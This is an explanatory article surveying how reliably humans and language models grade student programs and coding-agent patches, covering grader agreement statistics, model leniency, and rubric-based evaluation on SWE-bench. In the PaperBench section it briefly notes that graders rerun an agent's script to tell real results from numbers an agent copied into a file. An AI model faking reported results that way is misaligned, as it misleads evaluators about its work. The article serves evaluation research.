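Researchers usually judge an automatic grader by comparing its marks with people's marks, so the result depends on how well people agree with one another. Messer and colleagues measured this agreement among 28 third-year undergraduates, master's students and PhD students at King's College London, who were much like the graders the university normally hires. All knew Java well, but 21 had never graded before.

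The graders worked in seven groups of four. Everyone in a group graded the same 40 programs from a first-year course, in two batches of 20. The course had asked students to extend a predator-prey simulation, partly with features they invented themselves. The graders used the course's original rubric and gave each program four letter grades, from A++ to F, for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation.

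In the group that agreed most about correctness, all four graders gave the same correctness grade to only two of the 40 programs. Both got an F, one because it was just the course's template and the other because it didn't run. Another program did all the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which had no visible function. Two graders marked it down for this, to a D and a C−, while the other two gave it a B+ and an A+.

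The rubric's wording probably contributed to these differences. A program deserved a C if it worked on the "majority" of inputs and a D if it failed on "some", so a program that failed on a quarter of its inputs fitted both descriptions. Graders agreed most about the worst programs and least about those in the middle.

Two weeks after the first batch, each grader received a second batch. They weren't told that it included a program they had already graded. Six noticed. Of the other 22, only one gave the program the same four grades both times. Across all 28 graders, the correctness grade changed by an average of 1.79 steps, where one step is the difference between a B+ and a B. The other grades changed by an average of 1.25 to 1.57 steps. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently.

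### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who pass almost everyone will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the code. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing how much graders disagree with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all their grades at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agree no more than they would if their grades were shuffled. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

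Suppose two graders pass or fail ten programs and disagree about two of them. If they both pass four and both fail four, ten of their twenty grades are passes. Two grades drawn at random would differ 52.6% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526 = 0.62. If they instead pass all eight programs they agree on, eighteen of the twenty grades are passes, and two random grades would differ only 18.9% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.189 = −0.06, although the graders still agree on eight of the ten programs.

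For letter grades, Messer and colleagues used a version of alpha that treats larger gaps as worse disagreements. It averaged 0.22 for correctness and less than 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. But most of the grades were high, as in the second example. Gwet's AC2, a similar measure that is less affected by this, averaged between 0.59 and 0.64 for the four qualities. Readability had the lowest average alpha and the highest average AC2, so the study doesn't show clearly which quality is hardest to grade. Still, no average reached 0.667 on either measure, and the changed grades on the repeated program are evidence of inconsistency whichever statistic is used.

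### Getting people to agree

Experienced graders may be consistent with themselves even when they disagree with each other. In *Reliability in the Assessment of Program Quality by Teaching Assistants*, Scott and Ghinea (2015) asked five teaching assistants with more than a year's experience to rate 12 programs as pass, merit or distinction. Two weeks later the assistants rated the programs again, in a different order and with some of the names in the code changed. Alpha was 0.84 between an assistant's first and second ratings, but only 0.61 between different assistants. Having only three grades to choose from may have made it easier for the assistants to repeat their ratings.

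If each grader marks a different set of students, those assigned to a strict grader are at a disadvantage. A course can avoid this by having one person mark the same question for the whole class. *Improving the Reliability of Grading Written-Response Coding Questions* (Jin, 2026) describes a large introductory course that did this with two graders per question. If their scores differed by more than 20%, a further review settled the difference.

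Jin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between students' answers rather than between graders. The ICC was low for two questions. After the course clarified the rubric and regraded the answers, it was between 0.89 and 0.97. Without the answers that scored zero, it was between 0.83 and 0.88, presumably because graders easily agree on a zero. The course changed several things at once, so these figures don't show which change helped most.

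Messer and colleagues also cite evidence that training and better tools can make grading more consistent. In one course, teaching assistants' grades varied less after a workshop on using the rubric. Another course used ALOHA, a program in which graders fill in a rubric and choose from prepared comments. The most lenient grader's grades differed significantly from those of two stricter graders when they used a paper rubric, but there were no significant differences when they used ALOHA.

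### What the rubric changes for a language model

Pathak and colleagues had language models grade two sets of student programs. The first was 80 answers to a university exam in object-oriented programming, 20 from each of four mark ranges. The second was 150 programs for 25 problems on algorithms and data structures. Each problem had three correct programs, one wrong one, one that was too slow and one that did not compile. Two final-year students used question-specific rubrics to agree on a mark for every program.

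Pathak and colleagues tried three ways of using these rubrics. The whole-rubric method gives the model all the criteria at once. The pointwise method asks a yes-or-no question about one criterion at a time. The ensemble has several models grade each program and takes the most common score, or the rounded average if no score has a majority. They also ran the ensemble with a general rubric.

They compared the model's marks with the human marks using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. On the algorithm problems, switching from the general rubric to the question-specific ones raised the ensemble's correlation from 0.562 to 0.825. On the object-oriented exam, the switch made no real difference (0.904 with the general rubric and 0.900 with the specific one).

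Pathak and colleagues suggest that this is because the ensemble also received a model solution. Most answers to the object-oriented exam resembled it, so the models could work out what to look for without a detailed rubric. Students solved the algorithm problems in many ways, so a single solution was less useful. But the specific rubrics may not explain all of the improvement on those problems, because the ensemble that used them also had an extra step that identified the student's approach. The human graders had used the same rubrics too, which would tend to bring the models' marks closer to theirs.

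To find out whether a model was stricter than the human graders, Pathak and colleagues defined leniency as the average difference between the model's mark *m* and the human mark *h*, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 1:

leniency = (1/*N*) Σ(*m* − *h*),

where *N* is the number of programs. If the model gives one student 21 out of 35 and the human graders give 28, that student contributes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. These are the results for the object-oriented exam:

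| Method | Correlation with human marks | Leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, general rubric | 0.904 | −0.071 |
| Ensemble, specific rubric | 0.900 | −0.067 |
| Whole rubric, OpenAI model | 0.912 | 0.082 |
| Whole rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.840 | −0.008 |
| One criterion at a time | 0.742 | −0.329 |

Grading one criterion at a time produced scores that averaged 11.5 marks out of 35 below the human graders' scores. Pathak and colleagues found that a model shown a single criterion tended to give no mark unless the code met it completely, even with a prompt to be "liberal" with the marking. Some of these marks may have been rightly withheld, because the human graders were fairly lenient. For instance, they gave the mark for opening the "specified file" to the exam answer that always opened the same file.

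Leniency can hide errors because marks that are too high cancel out marks that are too low. A model that gives half the class 10 marks too many and the other half 10 too few has a leniency of zero. The mean absolute error avoids this by averaging the sizes of the differences and ignoring their direction.

### High correlation and wrong marks

Suppose a teacher gives five students 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a model gives them 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The correlation is 1, because lowering every mark by the same amount doesn't affect it. But if the pass mark is 50, four students who passed under the teacher's marks fail under the model's.

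The ICC for Pathak and colleagues' pointwise method was 0.38 in a form that counts such a shift as disagreement and 0.68 in a form that does not.

Recent models can produce shifts even larger than the 40 points in the example. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models grade 56 projects from a third-year statistics course. The students had chosen their own research questions, analysed data and written papers about the results. Teaching assistants had already marked the projects, and the comparison used 22 criteria worth 100 points in total. Here are four of the models:

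| Model | Average difference from the assistants' marks | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 13.9 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 14.0 | 0.46 |

Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks of the seven models, but it would have lowered an average mark of 80 to 39. For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the mean absolute error is almost the same as the average difference, which means that nearly every project got a lower mark than the assistants gave it. Haiku 4.5 came closest to the assistants' average but was the worst at telling which projects they thought were better. It also returned marks for only 50 of the projects. None of the models saw the results of running the students' code, which may have affected the marks they gave.

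A teacher could correct a constant shift by marking a sample of the work and adding the average difference to the model's marks. This doesn't help if the model puts students in the wrong order. Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026), in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, compared human and AI marks for 79 submissions and found a correlation of −0.18, which was not significantly different from zero. The average mark was 60 from the AI and 81 from the human graders. Two graders can give the same number of high marks to different students, so the similar distributions of the AI and human marks are not enough to support Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that both recognised a similar ranking of quality.

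Models are often stricter than teachers on short exercises too. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models grade 6,081 answers from four years of an introductory programming course. Each answer could earn 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Teachers gave an average of 0.73, while the models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.61. GPT-5 gave full marks to 30% of the answers, while teachers gave them to 63%.

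### Using a model as a third grader

When only one person has marked each program, nobody can tell whether a difference between that mark and the model's comes from the model or the person. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, therefore used two exams that two people had graded independently. The computer vision exam had 570 students and 35 points, and the machine learning exam had 1,038 students and about 65 points.

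On the computer vision exam, the two human graders' totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The average for each pair of graders ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. The models received the question, the rubric, a reference solution and the student's work, but did not run the code. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 3 Flash differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 points, GPT-5.5 by 2.43 and Claude Opus 5 by 3.54.

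Comparing these numbers with 2.61 flatters the models, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. Habibullah and colleagues therefore calculated how well each model would fit in as a third grader. For a student who gets *G*₁ and *G*₂ from the human graders and *M* from the model, they computed

*d* = ½(|*M* − *G*₁| + |*M* − *G*₂|) − |*G*₁ − *G*₂|.

If the human graders give 20 and 26 and the model gives 23, then *d* = 3 − 6 = −3. A negative average means the model's scores are closer to the human graders' scores than the human graders' scores are to each other. The average was −0.54 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.13 for Claude Opus 5. For GPT-5.5 it was 0.19, which is too close to zero to distinguish the model from a human grader.

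Any mark between the two human marks makes *d* negative, even if both people are wrong. Habibullah and colleagues therefore say that a negative average shows that a model is "more reliable, not more correct".

These results depended heavily on the prompt. The neutral prompt told the model to be "strict but fair". A harsher one told it to award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for a task that did not run correctly. With the harsher prompt, the average error rose to at least 8 points out of 35 for 14 of the 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Three of them gave almost everyone zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 had smaller errors, but these also rose, to 4.43 and 5.17 points.

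On the machine learning exam, the harsh prompt made seven of the open-weight models more accurate. Most of them had given marks that were too high on that exam, so the added strictness cancelled some of the error. A teacher who tuned the prompt on one exam could therefore make the marks less accurate on the next.

Habibullah and colleagues also trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams and tested them on work by students left out of the training. On the computer vision exam, the trained models' average errors were between 1.75 and 2.01 points, while the human graders differed by 2.83. After training, harsh prompts raised the errors by at most 0.32 points. The models learned the standards of these graders, who all worked at one university, so the models could also have learned mistakes that the graders shared.

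### Grading the same work again

A language model can give the same program different marks on different runs, because it usually picks its words partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) measured the effect in a 24-student machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. The students submitted notebooks, which combine code, text and charts, and instructors reviewed every AI mark before releasing it.

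Hajizada and colleagues graded 23 students' homework five times with each of four OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 gave 65% of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, gave only 13% of the students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The researchers think GPT-5 was less consistent mainly because they had to run it at a temperature of 1, while they could set GPT-4.1's temperature to 0.

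GPT-4.1's marks were repeatable but could still be far from the human ones. Hajizada and colleagues ran it on 171 older submissions from nine lab tests that course staff had graded. On one test, worth 130 points, the correlation with the staff's marks was 0.93, but the mean absolute error was 26 points. Across the nine tests, the error ranged from 4% to 20% of the available points.

In a smaller comparison, two instructors and the AI system each marked 26 questions for the same five students. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 between the instructors, and 0.87 and 0.84 between the system and each instructor. Five students are too few to show that the system is better than a second instructor. The instructors had also built the system, so it may reflect their views of what deserves a mark.

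Averaging several runs reduces random variation, but it can't correct a model that is always too strict. Alexander had seven models mark the same AI-written projects three times each, and a model's scores for the same project differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. The gap between Opus 5.5 and the teaching assistants was much larger, at 41 points.

### Agreement with an unreliable standard

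Human inconsistency can make a good automatic grader look worse than it is. Suppose two people grade the same course, and each mark they give is the true mark plus an independent random error of the same typical size. If their marks correlate at 0.64, a grader that always gave the true mark would correlate with either person's marks at only √0.64 = 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 in this course could therefore mean that the automatic grader is perfect, but in a course with very consistent human graders it would show that the automatic grader was making errors.

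Averaging several people's marks makes the comparison fairer by reducing their random errors, but it doesn't remove errors they share. Jukiewicz's results show how hard it can be to tell whether the teachers or the models are wrong. The ICC between the models' grades and the teachers' was between 0.20 and 0.47. Between each model's grades and the most common grade among all 18 models, it was mostly above 0.8. The teachers may have been too lenient, as Jukiewicz suggests, or the models may have shared mistakes. Each model's own grades also counted towards the most common grade, which raised the agreement between them.

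Disputed marks can be checked against the code. Grandel, Schmidt and Leach (2025) did this with GPT-4 in three university courses in *Applying Large Language Models to Enhance the Assessment of Java Programming Assignments*. For each rubric criterion, the model pointed to the relevant code and judged whether it was correct, and a person then checked the mistakes it reported. In the introductory course, this exposed 519 mistakes that the original graders had missed, of which 355 were missing or unhelpful comments and 25 affected what the program did.

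The original graders in that course had still been right on 97% of the criteria. Students met most of the criteria, so a grader could be right on most of them while marking few mistakes. According to Grandel and colleagues' figures, the assignments contained 805 known mistakes, and the original graders had found 286 of them (36%).

By contrast, 29% of the mistakes GPT-4 reported across the three courses were not real. It found all the known mistakes, but Grandel and colleagues had used its reports to correct the human grades, so that count excludes any mistakes that both the graders and GPT-4 missed.

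Experienced graders are inconsistent too. In METR's study, software maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged. Messer and colleagues argue that an automatic grader isn't good enough just because it disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other. They say this standard uses the weakness of human grading as a "convenient, low bar", and they would rather improve human grading as well.

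Researchers can test a grader without relying on human marks by planting mistakes in a project and checking whether the grader finds them. Alexander did this with seven copies of one AI-written project about earthquakes. In one copy, the code generated random numbers and labelled them as data from the US Geological Survey. The rubric required a mark of zero for this, and six of the seven models gave zero every time. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave this copy 100%, although its average mark for the students' projects had been the closest to the teaching assistants'.

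## Grading AI-written code with generated rubrics

A company that wants to find the best coding agent for its own software could have several agents fix old issues from its records and then compare their patches. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) explain why tests may not be enough for this. Some issues have no tests, or tests that miss part of the change. To run the tests, someone has to set up and maintain a working copy of each project with the right libraries and tools. Tests can also reject correct patches that differ from the original fix, as they do in SWE-bench. If a patch fails, the company still doesn't know how many of the requirements it met.

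A language model can apply a rubric just by reading the patch. But every task needs its own rubric, and good ones take a lot of work to write.

### Thousands of criteria written by hand

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from OpenAI in which agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not use their code. It has to write all the code itself, including a script that runs the experiments. The graders then run this script on a fresh computer, so they can tell real results from numbers that the agent copied into a file.

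Each paper's rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper. It branches into requirements for the paper's main contributions, which branch into smaller ones until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in a total of 8,316 yes-or-no requirements, with 69 in the shortest rubric and 1,963 in the longest.

Every requirement has a weight, and the score for a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a tree has a branch for the method, with weight 3, and a branch for the results, with weight 1. The method branch has two equally weighted requirements, and the agent meets one of them. The results branch has four, and the agent meets none. The total is (3 × ½ + 1 × 0)/4 = 37.5%. If all six requirements counted equally, it would be 17%. The tree prevents a part of the paper from counting for more just because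 someone divided it into more requirements.

Writing the rubrics was the slowest part of the project. Each one took tens of hours over several weeks, and one of the paper's authors helped check it. Starace and colleagues also tried having models write rubrics, but found that even the best, such as o1, couldn't reliably write one from start to finish.

Grading a single submission by hand could take an expert tens of hours, so a language model, o3-mini, did the grading instead. For each requirement, it received the paper, the rubric and the most relevant files from the submission. Grading a submission this way cost about $66.

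To test the judge, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared its verdicts with their own. The judge's F1 score was 0.83 overall, against about 0.5 for random guessing, but it varied by kind of requirement. The last column shows how the best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did on each kind.

| Kind of requirement | What the judge decides | Judge's F1 score | Agent's score |
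|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the code seems to implement a step correctly | 0.72 | 35.4% |
| Execution | Whether the script carried out the step | 0.82 | 1.8% |
| Result | Whether the output agrees with the paper | 0.94 | 0.7% |

Claude scored 21.0% overall. Almost all of that came from the code requirements, which the judge graded least accurately because it had to read the code without seeing the results of running it.

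A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code requirements, without running anything. o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48. How good an agent's code looks to a judge is therefore a weak guide to whether the agent can produce the results.

### Having an agent write the rubric

Fixing a bug is a much smaller task than reproducing a paper, and by January 2026 models could write useful rubrics for it. A model can get better results by trying a task many times and submitting its best attempt, if there is a way to identify the best one. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) used model-written rubrics to choose between patches. They also suggest using the rubric scores as rewards in training.

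The process starts with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It receives the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and has 30 turns to search and read the files. It can't see the developers' fix, the hidden tests or the project's history.

The agent then writes about 20 yes-or-no criteria in four groups, which Raghavendra and colleagues call axes. The examples below come from a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library. The program crashed when someone saved a chart containing a smaller inset chart and asked for the margins to be trimmed.

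| Axis | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File change | Whether the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient | The patch adds no unnecessary imports |
| Spec alignment | Whether the patch does what the issue asks | The fix works when the margins are trimmed |
| Integrity | Whether the patch weakens tests or makes unrelated changes | The function for creating insets keeps the same parameters |
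| Runtime | Whether the code should behave properly when it runs | The inset keeps its correct size and position |

Each criterion gets a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). Another model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the criteria and a patch, and decides whether the patch meets each criterion. It doesn't run any code. The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and the patch with the highest score wins.

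### Choosing the best of 16 patches

Raghavendra and colleagues had two open-weight models each write 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified. They compared rubrics with four other ways of choosing a patch, and used the benchmark's tests to count how many chosen patches resolved their issues.

| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
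| Most similar to the other 15 patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 estimates whether each patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| An agent writes tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| An agent writes its own patch, and GPT-5 looks for the most similar one | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| An agent writes a rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-32B's patches, a perfect choice would gain 28.8 percentage points over a random one. Choosing with the rubrics gained 18 points, and the best alternative, asking GPT-5 directly, gained 14.5. The difference of 3.5 points is modest, about 18 tasks out of 500, although the rubrics also gave the best results on the other model's patches.

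Most of the benefit seems to depend on Claude reading the project. When Claude wrote rubrics from the issue alone, the result for Qwen3-32B fell by 4 points, to slightly below the result from asking GPT-5 directly. Without the code, Claude wrote vague criteria, such as one about modifying "the kbd role implementation file". After searching the project, it could name the class and file to change.

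The model that writes the rubric also matters more than the model that applies it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics written by Qwen3-32B gave a result of about 43%, only a few points better than choosing at random, while rubrics written by the best models gave about 54%. Changing the judge from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting raised the result only from 52.6% to 55.0%.

### Objections to patches that pass the tests

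Some patches passed the tests but had low rubric scores. To find out whether the objections to them were reasonable, Raghavendra and colleagues examined passing patches that scored below 0.7 in a sample of 100 tasks. GPT-5, given the issue, the developers' fix and the tests as a guide, classified 54% of the objections as substantive, most often because the patch had missed the cause of the bug or an unusual case. It classified the other 46% as being of little use. For example, some criteria required one particular way of fixing the bug, and others repeated an objection already in the rubric.

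These percentages are uncertain because GPT-5 had also been the judge, at a lower reasoning setting. If it misinterpreted a patch the first time, it could easily have done so again and classed a mistaken objection as substantive.

The rubric for the Matplotlib bug has both kinds of criteria. One of Qwen3-32B's patches stopped the crash by giving the inset a size of zero. This patch passed the tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when trimming the margins and no longer placed it correctly in the saved picture. The criterion about size and position covers this mistake. But two other criteria each require the patch to set `self.figure` before calling a certain function. The crash happened because a drawing object was missing, so a patch could also fix it correctly by finding that object and passing it on, but that patch would lose marks on both criteria.

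### Using the score as a measurement

A grader that chooses one of 16 patches for a task only has to rank the best one first. Gerek and colleagues, at the company Faros AI, wanted the score to measure how much of a task each patch had completed. They adapted the method of Raghavendra and colleagues, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and telling it to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet. They also shortened the rubrics to a median of 10 criteria and used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

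They scored 7,291 patches for SWE-bench Verified from fifteen systems on its public leaderboard. For each task, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests would score higher than a randomly chosen patch that failed, counting a tie as half. For example, if the passing patches score 0.9 and 0.6 and the failing ones score 0.7 and 0.4, the passing patch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the probability is 0.75.

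Only 400 of the 500 tasks had both passing and failing patches. The average probability for these was 0.826, compared with 0.5 for random scores. The rubrics ordered the patches perfectly for 27% of the tasks and did no better than chance for 9%. Gerek and colleagues had used test results from 85 tasks in the benchmark to tune the agent's instructions, but the average for the other tasks was 0.838, so the tuning doesn't explain the result.

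The scores of passing and failing patches overlapped a lot. Passing patches averaged 0.836 and failing ones 0.513, but 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one. A high score is therefore not a safe reason to accept a patch.

Rubric scores may be better for comparing agents. Ranking the fifteen systems using only the scores of their failing patches, Gerek and colleagues got almost the same order as ranking them by the share of tasks resolved (a rank correlation of 0.968).

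The scores also separate passing from failing patches less well for better agents. The weakest system's passing patches scored 0.48 higher on average than its failing ones, but for the strongest system, which used Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was only 0.06. Strong agents may make mistakes that are harder to see by reading the code. Aggarwal and Hu also found that the tasks strong agents still fail are the most likely to have unfair tests, so some of these agents' failing patches may be correct.

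### Wrong criteria and wrong verdicts

A rubric score can be wrong because the agent left out a requirement or added one that the task doesn't impose. It can also be wrong because the judge was wrong about whether a patch meets a criterion.

Gerek and colleagues measured how much scoring and rubric writing each varied, using 400 patches for 100 tasks. When the judge scored the same patch five times with the same rubric, its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.020. When the agent wrote three separate rubrics for the same task, the standard deviation across rubrics was 0.081, about four times as large. Two rubrics for the same task ranked its four patches in the same order only about a third of the time.

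On average, though, the three sets of rubrics ranked passing patches above failing ones about equally well, with probabilities between 0.818 and 0.842. They also tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. Averaging the scores from several rubrics would even out more of the random variation than asking the judge again, but it would cost more, since writing a rubric cost about 25 cents and judging a patch cost half a cent.

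The experiment measured only consistency, so it doesn't show how often the criteria or the verdicts were wrong.

The developers' own patches scored 0.814 on average, and 9% of them scored below 0.5. Bad criteria probably explain some of the lost marks, but flaws in the patches or mistakes by the judge could explain others. The patches did worst on the file-change axis, perhaps because the rubrics were too specific about where the edits should go.

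The judge was clearly at fault in a task called django-10914. Django is a framework for building websites, and the task was to change the default for the setting that controls who can read and change uploaded files. The fix is to replace `None` with `0o644` in one line. Four agents submitted patches with the same effective change and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

The rubric for this task has 21 points, 11 of which come from four criteria that depend entirely on the changed line. The judge decided that three of the patches met all four criteria and gave them 16 points each. It decided that the fourth patch met none of them and gave it 5. Eight other patches combined the same change with extra ones, such as edits to the documentation. Across all twelve patches, the judge accepted the four criteria for five and rejected them for seven.

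The judge may have been inconsistent because it was given only the issue and the patch. Some of the criteria are about how Django uses the setting when it saves a file, and the code that does this isn't in the patch. The rubric made the problem worse because several of its questions had the same answer, so a single misreading removed more than half the marks.

Even the developers' patch scored only 0.76, because it didn't update the documentation or the tests. The agent's instructions limited criteria about documentation and tests to a weight of 1, but the agent gave two of them a weight of 2.

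In another task, astropy-8707, the judge gave a score of 0.943 to a patch that made part of the program unusable. Astropy is a library for astronomers, and the issue called for two of its functions to accept a second type of data. The patch added this feature but also left a stray `**kwargs):` in another function, so Python stops with an error when it tries to import that file. No criterion checked whether the edited files were valid Python, and the judge marked every runtime criterion as met.

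A syntax check would have found this mistake without running the project, and a grader could require code to pass one before scoring it. Other faults appear only when the program runs with the right libraries and data. To find those, a grader needs a working copy of the project, which rubrics were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Having people revise the rubric

People could check the criteria before the judge uses them. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. They first measured how consistently people judge patches. Three of the researchers each wrote rubrics for five bugs and used them to accept or reject 52 patches. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.31. Three new people who shared one set of rubrics had a kappa of 0.66.

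Each of the original three people also judged the patches again using a colleague's rubrics. Kappa between each person's two sets of verdicts ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, so the choice of criteria strongly affects people's verdicts too.

Shi and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft rubrics for 50 bugs that Google's automatic tools had found, such as a program reading a variable before giving it a value. Unlike the agents in the other two studies, Gemini saw the developers' fixes. One person edited each draft and another checked the edits.

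They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, usually by deleting something. In 31 rubrics, they removed or loosened unnecessary demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In 10, they changed criteria that fitted the developers' fix too closely, and in 9 they corrected factual errors, such as a wrong explanation of the bug.

Next, three of the researchers used the revised rubrics to judge 115 patches and discussed their disagreements. They decided that 44 were valid and 71 were not. Gemini judged the same patches with three different kinds of help. The numbers of mistakes here are calculated from the rates Shi and colleagues report.

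| What the judge received | Kappa | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' fix, without a rubric | 0.39 | 7 | 29 |
| The draft rubric | 0.38 | 15 | 19 |
| The revised rubric | 0.57 | 3 | 22 |

The draft rubrics were no better overall than showing the judge the developers' fix. Revising them cut false rejects from 15 to 3, but false accepts rose slightly. This would happen if the editors mostly removed requirements, since a shorter list is easier to meet. The researchers had initially disagreed about 14 of the 22 invalid patches that the judge accepted with the revised rubrics.

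As in Pathak and colleagues' study, the people who set the standard used the same rubrics as the judge, which may explain part of the improvement in kappa.

The editors added something to only three rubrics. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the drafts contained too much rather than too little. But someone reading a draft can easily spot a bad criterion and still overlook a missing one. Gerek and colleagues point out that finding omissions would require experts to list a task's requirements without relying on the generated rubric.

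### What agreement with the tests can show

Gerek and colleagues had no human verdicts on their patches, so they compared the rubric scores with the results of tests that are often faulty. Even a perfect grader would not get a perfect result this way. Suppose a task has five correct and five wrong patches, and a perfect grader scores each correct patch 1 and each wrong patch 0. If the tests wrongly pass one of the bad patches, there are six passing and four failing patches, which make 24 pairs of one passing and one failing patch. The grader puts 20 pairs in the right order and ties on the other four. With each tie counted as half, its result is 22/24, or 0.92.

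Faulty tests can also make a rubric look better than it is. If both the tests and the rubric's criteria require details of the developers' fix, a correct patch without those details will fail the tests and score poorly on the rubric, which counts in the rubric's favor. Claude's training data could have included these fixes, since they were public before it was trained. The rubrics were better at separating passing from failing patches when the passing ones resembled the developers' fix (0.872) than when they didn't (0.763). But 0.763 is well above chance, so resemblance to the fix can't explain the whole result.

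Some of the worst tests don't affect the average, because the calculation leaves out every task that has no passing patches. In django-16667, where the tests require the text "0-0-0" after someone enters an enormous year, none of the fifteen systems passed. Nine of their patches got a rubric score of 1, while the developers' patch got 0.77, and the rubrics may well be right here.

A patch for django-14122 passed the tests but got a rubric score of only 0.083. It was meant to stop Django from using a model's default sort order when grouping database records, but it also stopped Django from using sort orders that a programmer had requested explicitly. The tests missed this mistake, but one rubric criterion covered it. The judge also rejected the patch on several criteria that it arguably met, and two others only described the developers' method. The patch deserved to lose points, but 0.083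 is too low.

The average of 0.826 is good evidence that rubrics usually put patches in the same order as the tests do. It isn't evidence that a patch with a score of 0.8 meets 80% of the requirements, because the tests only divide patches into passing and failing. Gerek and colleagues suggest asking people to rank the patches for each task by how close they are to a finished solution. This would check the order of the failing patches, but not the size of the differences between their scores.

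## Turning a grade into feedback

Submission B, the program that should find the second-largest distinct value but doesn't remove duplicates, fails on the list [3, 3, 1]. A grader could tell B's author about this in five ways:

| Kind of feedback | Message |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The program failed one of four tests |
| Failing input | For [3, 3, 1], the function returned 3 instead of 1 |
| Location | The mistake is in the line that sorts the list |
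| Cause | The function counts the two 3s as different values |
| Next step | Remove duplicates before sorting |

Running the tests is enough to produce the verdict and the failing input. For the other three, the grader has to work out which part of the code is wrong and how to fix it.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Automated Feedback Generation for Programming Exercises* (Keuning, Jeuring and Heeren, 2018) examined 101 tools. Most of the feedback pointed out mistakes, and less of it helped students fix them or choose a next step. *A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (Frankford, Antensteiner and colleagues, 2025) cites the review's finding that 58.4% of the tools generated feedback by running tests, which helps to explain the emphasis on mistakes.

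The biggest change since then is the rapid adoption of language models, which can write about causes and next steps for almost any program. Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the landscape of automated feedback generation techniques for programming exercises*, conclude that these models outperform older techniques but still give some incorrect responses.

More detail doesn't always help. In *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019) divided 46 students into three groups. One group saw which tests failed, another also saw the expected and actual outputs, and the third got hints as well. The hints had no detectable effect on performance, though with such small groups the study could easily have missed a modest one. Frankford and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Chen and others,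 in which 76 students worked on three complex assignments. Students told where in a test their program had failed, with or without a hint, did better than those told only which tests had failed.

### Finding the smallest repair

One way to find a mistake is to look for a small change that makes the program correct. *Automated Feedback Generation for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Singh, Gulwani and Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a tool that does this using a reference solution and a teacher's list of likely corrections.

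One of their assignments is to differentiate a polynomial. The list [2, −3, 1, 4] stands for 2 − 3*x* + *x*² + 4*x*³, so the function should return [−3, 2, 12]. For a constant such as [5], it should return [0]. Here is a slightly simplified version of one student's program:

```
def derivative(poly):
    result = []
    if len(poly) == 1:
        return result
    for i in range(0, len(poly)):
        if poly[i] == 0:
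            continue
        result.append(i * poly[i])
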